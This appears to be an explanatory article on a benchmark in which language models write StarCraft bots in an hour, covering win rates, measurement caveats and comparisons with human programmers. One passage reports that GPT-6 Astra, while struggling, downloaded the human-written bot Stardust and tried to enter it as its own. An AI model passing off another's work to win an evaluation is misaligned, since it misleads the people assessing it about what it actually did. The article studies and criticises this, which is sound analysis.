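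GPT-6 Astra came first in the October version (McPheeters, 2026, *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2*), but its bots won only 7% of their games against the three strongest human-written bots, Stardust, PurpleWave and BananaBrain. That win rate corresponds to an Elo deficit of about 450 points. Claude Opus 5.5 had been level with GPT-6 Astra in September but was now well behind it. The models' reasoning settings and the harness had both changed between versions, so the results do not show which change caused Claude Opus 5.5 to fall behind.

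The best predictor of a model's score in October was how many practice games it had played against the seven strongest bots. The contest therefore seems to measure both how well a model writes code and how well it uses its hour. But the better models may simply have finished a working bot sooner and so had more time to practise.

On 2 October, GPT-6 Astra played in a separate three-way contest against Claude Opus 5.5 and Pluto, a human-written bot. *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival* (Kicevski, 2026) reports that the model was struggling when it downloaded Stardust and tried to use it in place of its own bot. McPheeters, who runs StarSkirmish, posted that day that he was "rolling back GPT-6 Astra's code so its not contaminated" and letting the model continue. A few hours later, he said the repaired bot could beat top-level entrants, according to 凤凰网's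 *直接搬用他人代码，OpenAI GPT‑6 Astra在《星际争霸》AI对战中作弊被抓包* (2026).

The 7% win rate two weeks later need not conflict with this, because it is an average over five bots, each written in an hour, while the contest involved a single bot that the model kept revising. "Can beat" is also a weak claim, since a bot that wins 7% of its games against an opponent has about a 50% chance of winning at least one of ten games.

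If Stardust had stayed in the contest under GPT-6 Astra's name, its wins would have been evidence of the skill of its author, Bruce Nielsen. The model would have shown only that it could find and run a strong program. Reusing good code is often sensible in ordinary software work, but the task here was to build a bot. Organisers who want to test original work should say so in the rules, block downloads and compare each entry with published bots. Even then, a model may reproduce ideas from bots it saw in training, just as human programmers may reuse ideas from bots they have studied.

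The bot's results measure the language model's ability to understand StarCraft well enough to write a program that plays it, and to improve that program through practice. Even without any copying, a win by the bot would not show that the model itself can play, because the model never has to react to an attack or manage an army during a game. Hans Berliner's backgammon program beat a world champion, but nobody concluded that Berliner could have done so himself.

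This ability should be compared with that of human programmers. The 7% win rate came from pitting an hour's work by a model against Stardust, a 2020 bot whose programmers had no such time limit. Organisers could give experienced bot writers several one-hour attempts each, with the same tools, practice opponents and restrictions as the models. They could then give both sides a day or a week to see whether the people catch up or fall further behind. To compare the models' bots with human StarCraft players, they would have to let people play against the bots.
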